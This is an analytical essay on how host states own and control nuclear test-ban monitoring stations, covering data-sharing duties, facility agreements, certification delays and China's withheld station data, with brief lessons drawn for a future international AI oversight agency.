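# Host-state control over nuclear-test monitoring stations, and what it implies for an international AI agency

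## How the test-ban monitoring network works and who runs it

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions everywhere, whether military or civilian. To check that states comply, the treaty provides for an International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. A secretariat in Vienna, part of the test-ban organization (CTBTO), supervises the network and collects its data. The stations are owned and operated by 89 host states. A host state is a country that has a station on its territory or has taken responsibility for one.

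People designing proposals for an international AI agency have good reason to ask what an international body can do when the governments it monitors own its instruments. Several governments now have a national evaluation institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Some of these institutes have privileged access, which lets them test a model before its release or with its safeguards removed. A new international agency would probably not get such access itself, at least at first. It would more likely depend on what the national institutes chose to send, roughly as the test-ban secretariat in Vienna depends on the countries that host its stations. The secretariat has worked this way since 1997, so there is a record to study. It is unclear how much of that record applies to AI, since testing a model is very different from running a seismometer.

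### A treaty that is not in force

Article I of the treaty, reprinted in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and obliges each party to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and the 1996 ban added underground tests. The ban has no lower limit, as CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) points out, so even a nuclear explosion with the force of a few kilograms of TNT violates it. No monitoring network can detect arbitrarily small explosions.

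The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in it have ratified it. The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, and that appeared on a list of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. These criteria brought in the states most able to build a bomb, but they also allowed any one of those states to prevent the treaty from taking effect.

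Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) counted 188 signatories and 179 ratifications when Tonga joined in July 2026. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, Robert Floyd, who heads the Vienna secretariat, told reporters in April 2026 that he saw no realistic prospect of any holdout ratifying alone; Washington, Moscow and Beijing would have to act together.

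The treaty requires a working verification system on the day it takes effect, and nobody could build one in 180 days. The signatories therefore set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build the network and operate it provisionally. All signatories sit in the commission's plenary, which sets policy. A Provisional Technical Secretariat does the daily work, with 340 staff from 92 countries in mid-2025 and a budget of about $139 million for that year. "CTBTO" usually refers to this commission and its secretariat, although the organization itself will not exist until the treaty takes effect.

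The commission is provisional, but it operates on a large scale. Its budgets since 1997 add up to about $3.1 billion, and the secretariat has certified 307 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, which means it has formally found that they meet the technical requirements.

### What the stations measure

Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground. They are the main tool for detecting underground tests, the only kind any state is known to have carried out since 1980.

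Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the sea. Water carries sound so well that 11 stations are enough to monitor the world's oceans. Six use hydrophones, underwater microphones connected to the shore by cable. The other five, called T-phase stations, use seismometers on land near the coast to detect the ground vibrations that sound waves from the sea produce when they hit the shore.

The full plan includes 60 infrasound stations, which measure the slight changes in air pressure caused by sound waves too low in frequency for people to hear. An explosion in the atmosphere sends out these waves over very long distances.

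All 80 radionuclide stations draw air through filters that trap radioactive particles, and 40 are also to have equipment that detects radioactive noble gases, chiefly xenon. These gases can seep out of an underground cavity even when the particles stay behind. The 16 laboratories analyse samples that need a closer look.

Radionuclide stations can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one by detecting fission products. The other three technologies detect waves, which can show that something released energy at a certain place and time, but a large chemical blast may leave much the same trace as a small nuclear one. Radionuclide evidence is slow to arrive because the wind has to carry it to a station. It can also be hard to interpret because reactors and medical-isotope factories release xenon too, and the background they create varies a great deal. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report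 2025* (2026), a project to understand that background has been running since 2008 with European Union funding.

The seismic network has two tiers. Its 50 primary stations must send data to Vienna continuously. Its 120 auxiliary stations also record continuously, but they only have to send Vienna data on request, over a connection that makes it available immediately. Roughly speaking, the primary stations detect events, and the auxiliary stations help analysts locate them precisely.

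### One measurement, from Kazakhstan to Vienna and out again

At 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, the network detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. In a statement, Floyd placed them in the far west of China, a region that includes Lop Nur, where China used to test its nuclear weapons (CTBTO, 2026). PS23, a primary seismic station in neighbouring Kazakhstan, recorded them, according to Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The United States later called what PS23 recorded a Chinese nuclear test.

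At a seismic station, a seismometer converts ground motion into an electrical signal, and a digitizer turns the signal into a stream of time-stamped numbers. A computer at the station then adds a digital signature, a step known as data authentication. Anyone who receives the data can use the signature to check that they came from that station and that nobody has altered them on the way.

Station staff work for the national operator, an institution of the host state, which usually has a contract with the secretariat in Vienna that pays for running the station. They keep the power on, replace what breaks and help to calibrate the instruments every year. Any equipment they need from abroad has to pass through the host state's customs. In 2025 the secretariat delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries.

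The treaty allows a station's data to go either straight to Vienna or first through a national data centre, which exchanges data with Vienna and analyses them for its own government. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* states that, in host countries, these centres can be central to running the stations and transmitting their data. Kazakhstan has one, which Kazakhstan National Data Center's *About Data Center* describes as part of the monitoring system.

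The data then travels over the Global Communications Infrastructure, a closed network of satellite, mobile, internet and land links that reaches more than 100 countries and territories. A contractor runs it for CTBTO, but eight signatories manage a subnetwork of their own. In 2025 the infrastructure carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day and was available 96.6 percent of the time, against a target of 99.5 percent. CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain station sites. Without those sites, availability was 99.6 percent.

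The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, the part of the secretariat that processes them. Software compares the signals from many stations and groups those that seem to have a common source. An event recorded by several stations is much easier to locate than one that shows up clearly at only one. Human analysts then review what the software proposes. In 2025 the commission's technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to supply their starting point. The results go into bulletins that give each event's time, place and size, with margins of error. The centre also applies standard screening tests, which mark events that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear phenomena and score how well each event fits.

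Finally, any state that has signed the treaty can receive all the raw data or only the bulletins, according to CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*. Authorized users get access through secure accounts. Member states receive the basic facts within hours of a suspected nuclear test. A state suspected of testing has access to the same data as its accuser, provided both have signed the treaty.

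The host controls or can influence the first half of this chain, including the land, the building, the electricity, the staff and customs clearance. Where data pass through a national data centre or a locally managed subnetwork, this extends to part of the transmission. Authentication signatures let Vienna detect altered data, but they cannot make a silent station transmit. In June 2020 the suspect was China, but the instrument that mattered most was in Kazakhstan, so China did not control it.

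### Vienna reports and governments judge

The secretariat does not rule on whether a state has broken the treaty. Under the treaty's Protocol, states make the "final judgements" about the nature of any event in the data centre's bulletins. The dispute over June 2020 is an example.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026) responded that the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion at that time. Eleven days later Floyd described the two small events. He said that the network can currently identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and that these events were far below that level. Nobody could determine their cause with confidence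 from the network's data alone.

Governments and outside experts then responded. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region. Its compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Explosions can produce that pattern, but so can earthquakes, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

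The small signal does not rule out a Chinese nuclear test either. DiNanno alleged that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling in hard rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller than it was. The United States and China had access to the same network data but drew opposite conclusions, and neither has to accept anyone else's interpretation.

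In practice, the secretariat separates reporting from judging less strictly than the Protocol suggests. After claims spread on social media that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests, it shared its own analysis. Floyd, quoted by Rudaw, said the tremors were entirely consistent with earthquakes and that the countries of the world had "breathed a sigh of relief". That comes close to a verdict, but he was still describing what the data fitted, and the network had been able to characterize these events.

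For harder cases, the treaty has three further mechanisms. Under consultation and clarification, a state could ask another to explain a suspicious event, and the other would have to answer within 48 hours. In an on-site inspection, an international team would search the site for evidence of an explosion. Confidence-building measures include voluntary notices of large chemical blasts, such as those used in mining, so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear ones. All three mechanisms start only when the treaty enters into force, so no state can yet use it to demand an answer from China within 48 hours or to have inspectors sent to Lop Nur.

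Governments have their own national technical means, such as satellites and seismic stations, but they share the findings only when it suits them. The monitoring network is the only part of the treaty's verification system already operating, so a host's control over its stations matters more today than it would if inspectors could investigate a doubtful signal.

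## Who owns the stations and whether hosts must send data

In August 2019 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that handing over data from "our national stations" was voluntary (Finnegan 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*). The remark conflates three questions that the treaty treats separately: who owns a station, who has authority over it, and whether the host must send its data. Russia owns its stations, but that alone does not entitle it to keep the data.

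### Ownership and authority

Article IV, paragraph 17 of the treaty places the monitoring system "under the authority of the Technical Secretariat" but makes the host states owners and operators of every facility. Hosts also own the equipment that the secretariat buys for them. Under CTBTO's *Draft Agreement/Arrangement* (2022), the template for its agreements with hosts, equipment for permanent installation, such as a digitizer, becomes the host's property as soon as it enters the country.

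The secretariat's authority over the stations is narrow. It supervises and coordinates the network, and it writes the operational manuals that set the standards for each type of station. Once the treaty is in force, those manuals will need the approval of the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states. CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* likewise explains that a station is under CTBTO's authority in the sense that it must follow CTBTO's rules. If a station's performance drops below the agreed level, the International Data Centre must notify those responsible at once. The treaty gives the secretariat no power to take over the station or give orders to the host's technicians.

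The treaty does not explain why hosts own the stations, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer from the rest of the text. Article IV requires verification to proceed with "full respect for the sovereignty of States Parties" and in the least intrusive manner that still meets its objectives. Without host ownership, dozens of governments would have had to accept foreign-owned monitoring stations on their soil, some of them close to military sites. Sovereignty was an issue in the negotiations. The US government's analysis of the treaty, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Article IV*, reports that several states had reservations about any mention of national technical means and proposed adding the words about respect for sovereignty to the clause that mentions them.

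Many of the stations also existed already. Countries were exchanging seismic data and setting up stations together for scientific purposes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' text. The treaty's funding rules refer to upgrading existing facilities, and they provide for new auxiliary seismic stations only where no suitable station exists. Under its founding text, the Preparatory Commission was to take over a technical test that a group of scientific experts had begun, and to move from that test to the permanent network without a break. To own the network, CTBTO would have had to acquire these stations from the national institutes that ran them, which would have cost money and taken years.

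As a result, states outside the treaty can also take responsibility for stations, according to the US analysis. Pakistan, which has not signed the treaty, is on CTBTO's list of hosts.

### What the treaty requires of a host

Under the treaty, owning a station brings duties. In Article IV, paragraph 3, each party undertakes to cooperate in verification, including by "providing data obtained from national stations" that belong to the network. These are the stations Ryabkov had in mind.

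The Protocol, an annex to the treaty, sets out the host's duties in more detail. Under paragraph 4 of its first part, a host must give the secretariat authority to enter a station and check the equipment and communication links, and must agree to whatever changes the station needs to meet the agreed requirements. Paragraph 6 commits the parties to an international exchange of seismic data. Paragraphs 7 and 8 set different duties for primary and auxiliary stations, and paragraph 7 requires "uninterrupted data" from the primary ones. It does not name the sender, but read with Article IV, paragraph 3, it can only mean the host. These provisions all use mandatory language ("shall", "undertakes").

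Article IV, paragraph 6 also forbids parties to interfere with elements of the verification regime. It is less clear whether this ban covers a host that switches off its own station. The US analysis gives destroying, blinding and jamming as examples of interference, but it is discussing another state's national technical means. Deliberately switching off a station has much the same effect on the network as those acts would.

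However, a host could cite paragraph 6, which preserves each state's right to protect sensitive installations and activities unrelated to the treaty, and paragraph 7, which adds a right to keep unrelated confidential information from getting out. Suppose an accident at a weapons site releases isotopes that a radionuclide station downwind is about to record. The host could argue that the readings would reveal a secret project unrelated to nuclear tests. Nothing in the text rules out this argument, though it is weak because a radionuclide station samples whatever the wind brings, and the host knew that when it accepted the station.

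### Who pays

CTBTO pays most of the costs. Under Article IV, paragraph 19, it pays to build, upgrade, operate and maintain the primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations, to secure them physically where appropriate, and to authenticate their data and send it to Vienna. For auxiliary seismic stations, paragraph 20 has the organization pay for upgrades, new stations where none exists, data authentication and transmission, and any other costs of supplying the data that the manuals specify, while the host pays ordinary running costs. This division has become a practical problem as equipment ages. In 2025 the secretariat gave signatories costed options that covered the treatment of auxiliary stations, according to CTBTO.

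A host can also build or upgrade a station at its own expense and recover the money through a lower contribution to the organization. The reduction may not exceed half of its contribution in any year, but the host can spread it over several years or share it with another state. All of these rules were written to apply once the treaty is in force. Until then, the resolution that set up the Preparatory Commission, reproduced by CTBTO (2022), applies them with adjustments and requires signatories to pay for provisional operation.

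Under paragraph 19, the organization pays only to the extent that facilities are "agreed by the relevant State and the Organization to provide data". This is more naturally read as a limit on funding, which keeps the organization from paying for stations whose terms nobody has settled. A reluctant host could try to argue that it means no station has to supply data until its government has agreed, station by station. But the duty to provide data is in paragraph 3, which has no such condition, and a funding rule would be an odd place to put an exemption from it.

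The two readings may have the same effect in practice, because the Protocol also requires the host and the secretariat to "agree and cooperate" on building, running and financing each station. A government that never agrees receives no money and sends no data, whether or not it has a legal duty to send it.

### Facility agreements

A host and the CTBTO settle these terms in a facility agreement. By the CTBTO's count, 50 of the 89 hosts had signed one at the end of 2025, and 42 agreements were in force. Côte d'Ivoire signed in March 2026. Hosts with an agreement in force have about 55 percent of the network's facilities, and hosts that have not signed one have 39 percent.

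The hosts without an agreement include China and the United States, but also Germany, Japan and Sweden, so a missing agreement is poor evidence of bad faith. A signed agreement can also take years to enter into force. Israel signed in 2004 and its agreement took effect in 2014, while Italy's, signed in 2006, is still not in force. Kazakhstan, whose station PS23 recorded the disputed events of June 2020, took a little over four years to bring its agreement into force after signing.

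Under the CTBTO's template, the host government must test, operate and maintain its stations, keep them secure, calibrate the instruments and transmit the data. It must store data and samples for at least seven days, so it should be able to send readings late after a short break in communications. If something fails, it must tell the CTBTO what went wrong and how long the repair is likely to take. It must also exempt the CTBTO from taxes and customs duties. The secretariat has a right of access, but only under procedures it has discussed with the host.

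The template has no clause that lets a host withdraw. An agreement based on it stays in force until a permanent agreement replaces it after the treaty takes effect. The template also does not provide for a court or an arbitrator to settle disputes. The two sides consult, and if that fails, either may ask the commission for "advice and assistance".

Russia negotiated its own version of the template, which the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2019) reproduces. The two sides signed it in Vienna on 22 March 2005, and it came fully into force on 27 December 2006. It makes the Ministry of Defence and the Academy of Sciences responsible on the Russian side. Several of its terms leave Russia more control than the template does.

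| Subject | CTBTO's template | Russia's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a visit | Consultation at least 14 days before the team arrives | Consultation at least 60 days before work starts, and written details of staff and equipment at least 45 days before |
| Visiting staff | Vienna chooses after consultation; the host may refuse individuals | Vienna submits a list, normally of 30 people at most; Russia has 45 days to object |
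| Route of the data | Open to negotiation: directly, through a national data centre or through other nodes | Through Russia's national data centre, over a Russian subnetwork |
| National law | Applies to particular matters, such as visas and utilities | Governs how Russia carries out the whole agreement |
| Secrecy | Follows the treaty and the commission's decisions | Adds that Vienna will receive no Russian state secrets |
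| Disputes | Consultation, then advice from the commission | A joint committee that decides by mutual agreement |

For the other hosts, the secretariat in Vienna has to rely on a looser mix of documents. The United Nations' *Annex 6, Model arrangement* (1998) allowed the secretariat and a host to settle the terms for a certified station in a formal agreement, a memorandum of understanding or an exchange of letters. The secretariat also has draft operational manuals and its contract with the national operator, known as the post-certification contract. Such a contract can commit a seismological institute to deliver a service, but it is a much weaker basis for holding the government to anything, especially if the government stopped the data.

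### The claim that sending data is voluntary

Ryabkov made his remark twelve days after an explosion at a Russian military test site killed five people. By then, four Russian stations had stopped transmitting. He said that handing over station data was "entirely voluntary for any country". According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl*, he added that the accident was not a matter for the CTBTO. A CTBTO spokesperson also told Finnegan that data sharing was "not binding", partly because the treaty cannot be fully implemented until the remaining states ratify it.

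Neither article gives Ryabkov's legal reasoning. His conclusion holds only if the treaty does not yet require hosts to send data, no other legal instrument requires it, and the general duty of signatories not to undermine a treaty before it takes effect does not cover station data.

He was right about the treaty itself. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties, allows states to apply a treaty provisionally if it contains a clause to that effect or if they have otherwise agreed to do so. Bauer and O'Reilly, two secretariat officials who wrote about the test-ban treaty's legal status in a personal capacity in 2016, point out that it has no such clause, so states would need another mechanism, such as a special conference. Rebecca Johnson, a historian of the negotiations, suggested in a 2018 paper for the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium that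 the states that have ratified the treaty could agree among themselves to apply it provisionally. Her proposal implies that they are not already doing so. Russia has rejected the idea outright, and a statement from its embassy in Botswana says the treaty "can never be fulfilled on a temporary basis".

The 1996 founding resolution is a more promising source of a duty to send data. It instructs the Preparatory Commission to supervise the monitoring system's "provisional operation as necessary", a task that CTBTO (2025) still lists among the commission's duties. Bauer and O'Reilly stress the words "provisional operation" and treat the resolution as a source of legal obligations. The preamble to Russia's facility agreement gives their view some support, since it records that Russia ratified the resolution in 2000, and governments do not normally ratify political declarations. But the resolution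 gives the commission a mandate to run the network and does not order any host to transmit data, so Ryabkov would have had a respectable case if there were no other source of a duty.

The resolution also gave the commission the power to conclude international agreements, as CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains, and Russia had concluded one. Article 16 of this facility agreement commits Russia to send its stations' data to the International Data Centre and to report any problem along with the expected repair time. Both duties apply before the test-ban treaty takes effect, since facility agreements are meant to govern that period, as CTBTO itself says.

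This makes the spokesperson's concession puzzling. CTBTO had signed the agreement and, in 2013, registered it with the United Nations. The spokesperson's reason was that the treaty still lacks ratifications, but that has no bearing on a separate agreement already in force.

Russia could still have tried several defences. The agreement refers to operating stations provisionally "as necessary", and Russia could have relied on those words, although the sentence about transmitting data does not contain them. A defence based on Russian law would have been harder to dismiss. States cannot normally use their own legislation to excuse a breach of an international agreement, but this agreement provides that Russia will carry it out in accordance with Russian law.

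A host's best defence for withholding data is probably the agreement's ban on transferring state secrets. But the next paragraph of the agreement makes most of the information the two sides exchange confidential and exempts the station data that hosts provide under the treaty, so the drafters evidently did not expect that data to be secret. Even a successful secrecy defence would not make transmission voluntary, because a government that invokes an exception concedes that it has a general duty to send the data.

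None of this proves that Russia broke the agreement in 2019. A host that promptly reports a real equipment fault complies with the agreement. The test-ban organization in Vienna said at the time that the Russian operators had reported communication and network problems.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, even before it enters into force. Carlson (2019) invokes this rule in discussing the test-ban treaty's legal position, but calls it disputable whether the ban on testing has become customary law, which would bind states regardless of the treaty. In 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states recognized under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared that a nuclear explosion would defeat the test-ban treaty's object and purpose (EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, 2018).

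The rule is much harder to apply to a station that stops sending data. Article 18 prohibits certain acts, whereas sending data is something a host must keep doing every day. A station that stops for a week can resume without defeating the treaty's purpose. The case for a breach would be stronger if a government permanently removed its stations, because the network might then not be ready when the treaty takes effect. On this point, Ryabkov's position holds for an ordinary outage.

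His claim fails for Russia and the other hosts with facility agreements in force, because of those agreements. It is much closer to the truth for the remaining hosts, so an American or Chinese official could have made it with more justification than a Russian one. Russia's position has not changed since, at least on paper. The CTBTO still listed Russia's agreement as in force in 2026, nearly three years after Moscow revoked its ratification of the treaty.

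### What would change if the treaty took effect

If the treaty entered into force, every host that had joined it would have to send data, with or without a facility agreement. Those hosts would include China, Russia and the United States.

It would also create an Executive Council to which complaints could be taken. At present, a dispute over a station that has stopped transmitting can go no further than the Preparatory Commission. Article II, paragraph 48 would require the secretariat to inform the Council promptly of any problem in its work that it could not resolve with the state concerned. That is a stronger role than the secretariat would have over suspected tests, which are for governments to judge. It could report that a station had stopped transmitting without accusing anyone of a test.

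Any party could also raise the matter itself. Under paragraph 41, the council would consult the host and could ask it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the council thought more was needed, it could notify all parties, recommend measures, or refer the case to the Conference, the annual meeting of all parties. Such decisions would need the votes of two-thirds of all council members, or 34 of 51, and a host with a seat would keep its vote under these rules.

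Large hosts would often have a seat on the body that judges complaints about them. Each region must fill at least a third of its seats on the basis of nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty, along with criteria that include the number of monitoring stations a state has. This would give the countries whose stations matter most an advantage in getting seats.

Under Article V, the Conference could restrict or suspend the treaty rights and privileges of a party that ignored a request to remedy its conduct. Those might include its vote, or perhaps its access to other countries' data. Losing that access would hurt a government that relied on the network to watch its neighbours. The Conference could not expel the party, because Article II protects membership.

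Tougher action would require a more serious charge than withholding data. The Conference may recommend collective measures, a joint response that could include sanctions, where a breach of the "basic obligations" threatens the treaty's purpose. Those obligations, set out in Article I, concern nuclear explosions. Withholding data breaches Article IV, so it would not qualify by itself. The right to demand an explanation within 48 hours has the same limit. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, describe that procedure as a way to resolve doubts about whether a state has carried out or taken part in a nuclear explosion. To use it against a host whose station had stopped sending data, a government would have to allege that the host was hiding a test.

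Outside bodies would not add much pressure. The Conference could refer the case to the United Nations, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto Security Council action. The International Court of Justice could rule on a dispute only if both sides consented. With the General Assembly's permission, the Conference or the Executive Council could ask the court for an advisory opinion, which would carry weight but not bind the host.

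These remedies would probably be enough for a host that had let a station decay or was quarrelling over money, because fixing the problem would be easier than facing a deadline and a vote in front of the other parties. They look weak against a government with something to hide, which might well accept losing some treaty rights to avoid exposing a secret test or weapons programme.

The treaty organization in Vienna could not easily work around such a host either. The treaty allows temporary arrangements to cover for a broken-down station for up to a year, renewable for one more, but only if the states directly affected agree. Permanent changes to the list of stations also need those states' consent.

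## Certification and how a host can delay it

A station joins the network only when the secretariat in Vienna certifies it. The station must meet the technical requirements and send tamper-proof data that reach Vienna, in the words of an early CTBTO notice, "in an uninterrupted stream". The secretariat alone decides whether to certify, but it can do so only after the station has been built, secretariat staff have visited it and it has sent data for months. None of this can happen without the host, so a government can keep a station out of the network for years without openly refusing anything.

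### From site survey to operating contract

CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* lists four steps: site survey, installation, certification and operation. Two further stages affect how much control a host has. The first is testing and evaluation, which comes before the decision to certify. The second is revalidation, in which the secretariat reviews a certified station's status again whenever a change, often new equipment, significantly affects its detection capability or its data.

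| Step | What happens | What the host side has to agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Site survey | Specialists check the location given in the treaty and fix the exact site | Access to the land |
| Installation | A contractor, usually the winner of an international tender, builds the station | Use of the site, building work and the import of equipment |
| Testing and evaluation | The station sends data to Vienna, where staff assess its performance | A testing contract with the operator and an open data link |
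| Certification visit | A team from Vienna inspects the station and tests it | Entry for the team, and the repair of any faults |
| Certification | A group within the secretariat decides | Nothing |
| Operation | The national operator runs the station | A post-certification contract |
| Revalidation | The secretariat reviews the station after a significant change | Fresh documents and data, and any corrections |

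*Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*, written around 2000 by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, gives the best description of the middle steps. It explains how Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, prepared US stations for approval. The secretariat's procedures may have changed since then, but the sequence matches the CTBTO's later outlines.

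To begin certification, the operator has to document who owns the land and whether any restrictions apply to it, the sensor coordinates, the power supply, the physical security, the communications equipment and its licences, and the staff and their experience. Most of this information can come only from the host side, and some of it may be sensitive if the station is close to a military site.

Next the station has to run for a long period, at least three months for some types, while engineers look for outages, gaps and spikes in the data. Changing the station's configuration during this period can delay the evaluation. Then the team from Vienna arrives and may cut the power to see whether the station recovers, reboot the system, remove the satellite time signal, or change the station's authentication keys remotely.

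After the visit, the team sends the host a formal list of issues. Some are faults that the host must correct before certification, and the rest are strong recommendations, requests for more information or corrections to the documents. The host and the team then discuss the list until the team is satisfied. Herrington and colleagues mention no deadline for the host's replies. The Americans, who wanted their stations certified, held a mock visit beforehand to find the faults themselves. A less willing government could take a year over the documents, postpone the visit or leave a fault unrepaired, and officials in Vienna would find it hard to tell whether the delay was deliberate or the host's institute was overworked.

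The operator needs a contract, separate from certification, that settles who will run the station after certification and on what terms. If the two parties have not agreed on one by the end of the testing phase, the network has a certified station that nobody is under contract to operate.

Revalidation later reopens part of the certification process. In 2025 the secretariat revalidated ten stations, in countries including Argentina and Venezuela, and a noble gas system in Brazil, but certified only one new station. As equipment ages, a growing share of this work will involve stations that were certified long ago. A host could also delay revalidation, but the station would already be working and the secretariat would be used to receiving its data.

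### How many stations are certified

At the end of 2025, according to CTBTO, 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified, or 91 percent.

| Station type | Planned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Contract under negotiation | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
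| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 321 | 293 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

An "installed" station is fully built and could start testing, but it may not be sending data to Vienna. The noble gas equipment was further behind, with 32 of 40 planned systems in place and 26 certified. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories were certified to analyse particles, but only five to analyse noble gases.

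The 2026 total is at least 294, because the secretariat certified IS54, an American infrasound station in Antarctica, on 5 October. The two stations under construction in the table were probably IS54 and Beijing's IS15, which CTBTO still listed as under construction in 2026.

Certification has slowed almost to a stop. In 2003 the secretariat certified 33 stations and three laboratories, as CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003* records. By the middle of 2013 it had certified 264 stations, according to CTBTO (2013). It then took twelve and a half years to add 29 more, fewer than in 2003 alone. Some slowing was inevitable, since the secretariat would have finished the easy stations first. The few stations that remain have difficult sites or difficult hosts, and China has more than its share of them, including four of the eight that are installed but not certified.

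### China's stations before 2018

China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. China has twelve places in the monitoring network: two primary and four auxiliary seismic stations, three radionuclide stations, two infrasound stations and a laboratory.

For years, the International Data Centre in Vienna received no data from China's monitoring stations, although most were in place by August 2013. That month, CTBTO's *China’s Foreign Minister Wang Yi reaffirms commitment to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013) put the stations' cost at about $11 million and reported that ten of the eleven would be in place once work at Kunming, in the southwest, was finished. None was connected to the data centre, and China and the CTBTO had spent two years discussing "technical and other issues" about the data.

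The "other issues" probably mattered more, because at least some of the stations already worked well. RN21, a radionuclide station in Lanzhou, detected radioactivity from the Fukushima reactor accident in 2011. CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016) reports that the station's operator, a provincial disease-control body, later said the readings helped give local people accurate information. So China was using the station's data at home while none of it went to Vienna.

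The Chinese military was involved in the decision to connect the stations. Its General Armament Department, which was responsible for weapons and equipment, oversaw China's technical cooperation with the test-ban organization. In August 2013 Lassina Zerbo, who had just become head of the organization's secretariat, visited China on his first official trip. He and the department's deputy head, Zhang Yulin, agreed to go ahead with sending data. They reached this agreement within days of Zerbo taking office, after two years of talks, which suggests that the main obstacle by then was political.

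In September several Chinese station managers went to Vienna for two days of training. Much of it, according to CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers*, covered how to enter into contracts for the testing and evaluation phase. An institute that has never signed such a contract with an international body may need months to work out who is allowed to sign it, which could explain part of the delay but hardly all of it.

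Data from key Chinese stations began to arrive on 1 January 2014. CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014) reports that Zerbo praised China's "dedication" to the treaty and urged other countries with "unresolved issues" over their stations to follow its example. China had only begun the test phase, more than seventeen years after signing the treaty.

The first certification took almost three more years. RN21 passed in December 2016, when five other Chinese stations were also sending data regularly. Four more stations followed in 2017. According to CTBTO's *2017*, the secretariat certified the radionuclide station in Guangzhou (RN22) on 13 September, the primary seismic stations at Hailar (PS12) and Lanzhou (PS13) on 27 November, and the radionuclide station in Beijing (RN20) on 8 December. The two seismic stations are arrays of nine sensors each, and both filled an important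 gap in the network's coverage of the region. Their data travel to Vienna through China's national data centre in Beijing, over China's own subnetwork, so somebody in Beijing can interrupt the data from both stations without visiting either one.

At the end of January 2018 the two sides held a ceremony for the five stations. Arms Control Association's *Five Chinese Test Detection Stations Certified* reports that Zerbo called China a "positive example" and that Wang Yi, the foreign minister, promised to promote the certification of more stations. Later that year, all five stopped sending data.

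### The gap of 2018 and 2019

Two explanations for the gap became public in April 2020. The first came from the U.S. State Department, which expressed concern in its *Executive Summary of Findings on Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control* (2020) that China might not be keeping to its moratorium on nuclear testing, as the United States understood that commitment. The department cited heavy activity and digging at Lop Nur, the use of chambers that can contain explosions, and a lack of transparency that included "frequently blocking the flow of data" from the monitoring stations.

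The department raised a concern but did not claim to have shown that China had tested. American officials also accepted that other explanations for the missing data were more plausible than a hidden test, although they could not rule out a test. Much of the news coverage omitted this concession.

A CTBTO spokeswoman quoted in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* gave the second explanation. She said that all the certified stations stopped transmitting in 2018, after testing and certification were complete, while negotiations with the Chinese operators over post-certification contracts continued. She said the negotiations ended in August 2019, all five stations started sending data again, and there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019.

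The two accounts agree that data from certified stations stopped for more than a year and came back in August 2019. They differ on the cause, and each explains something the other does not.

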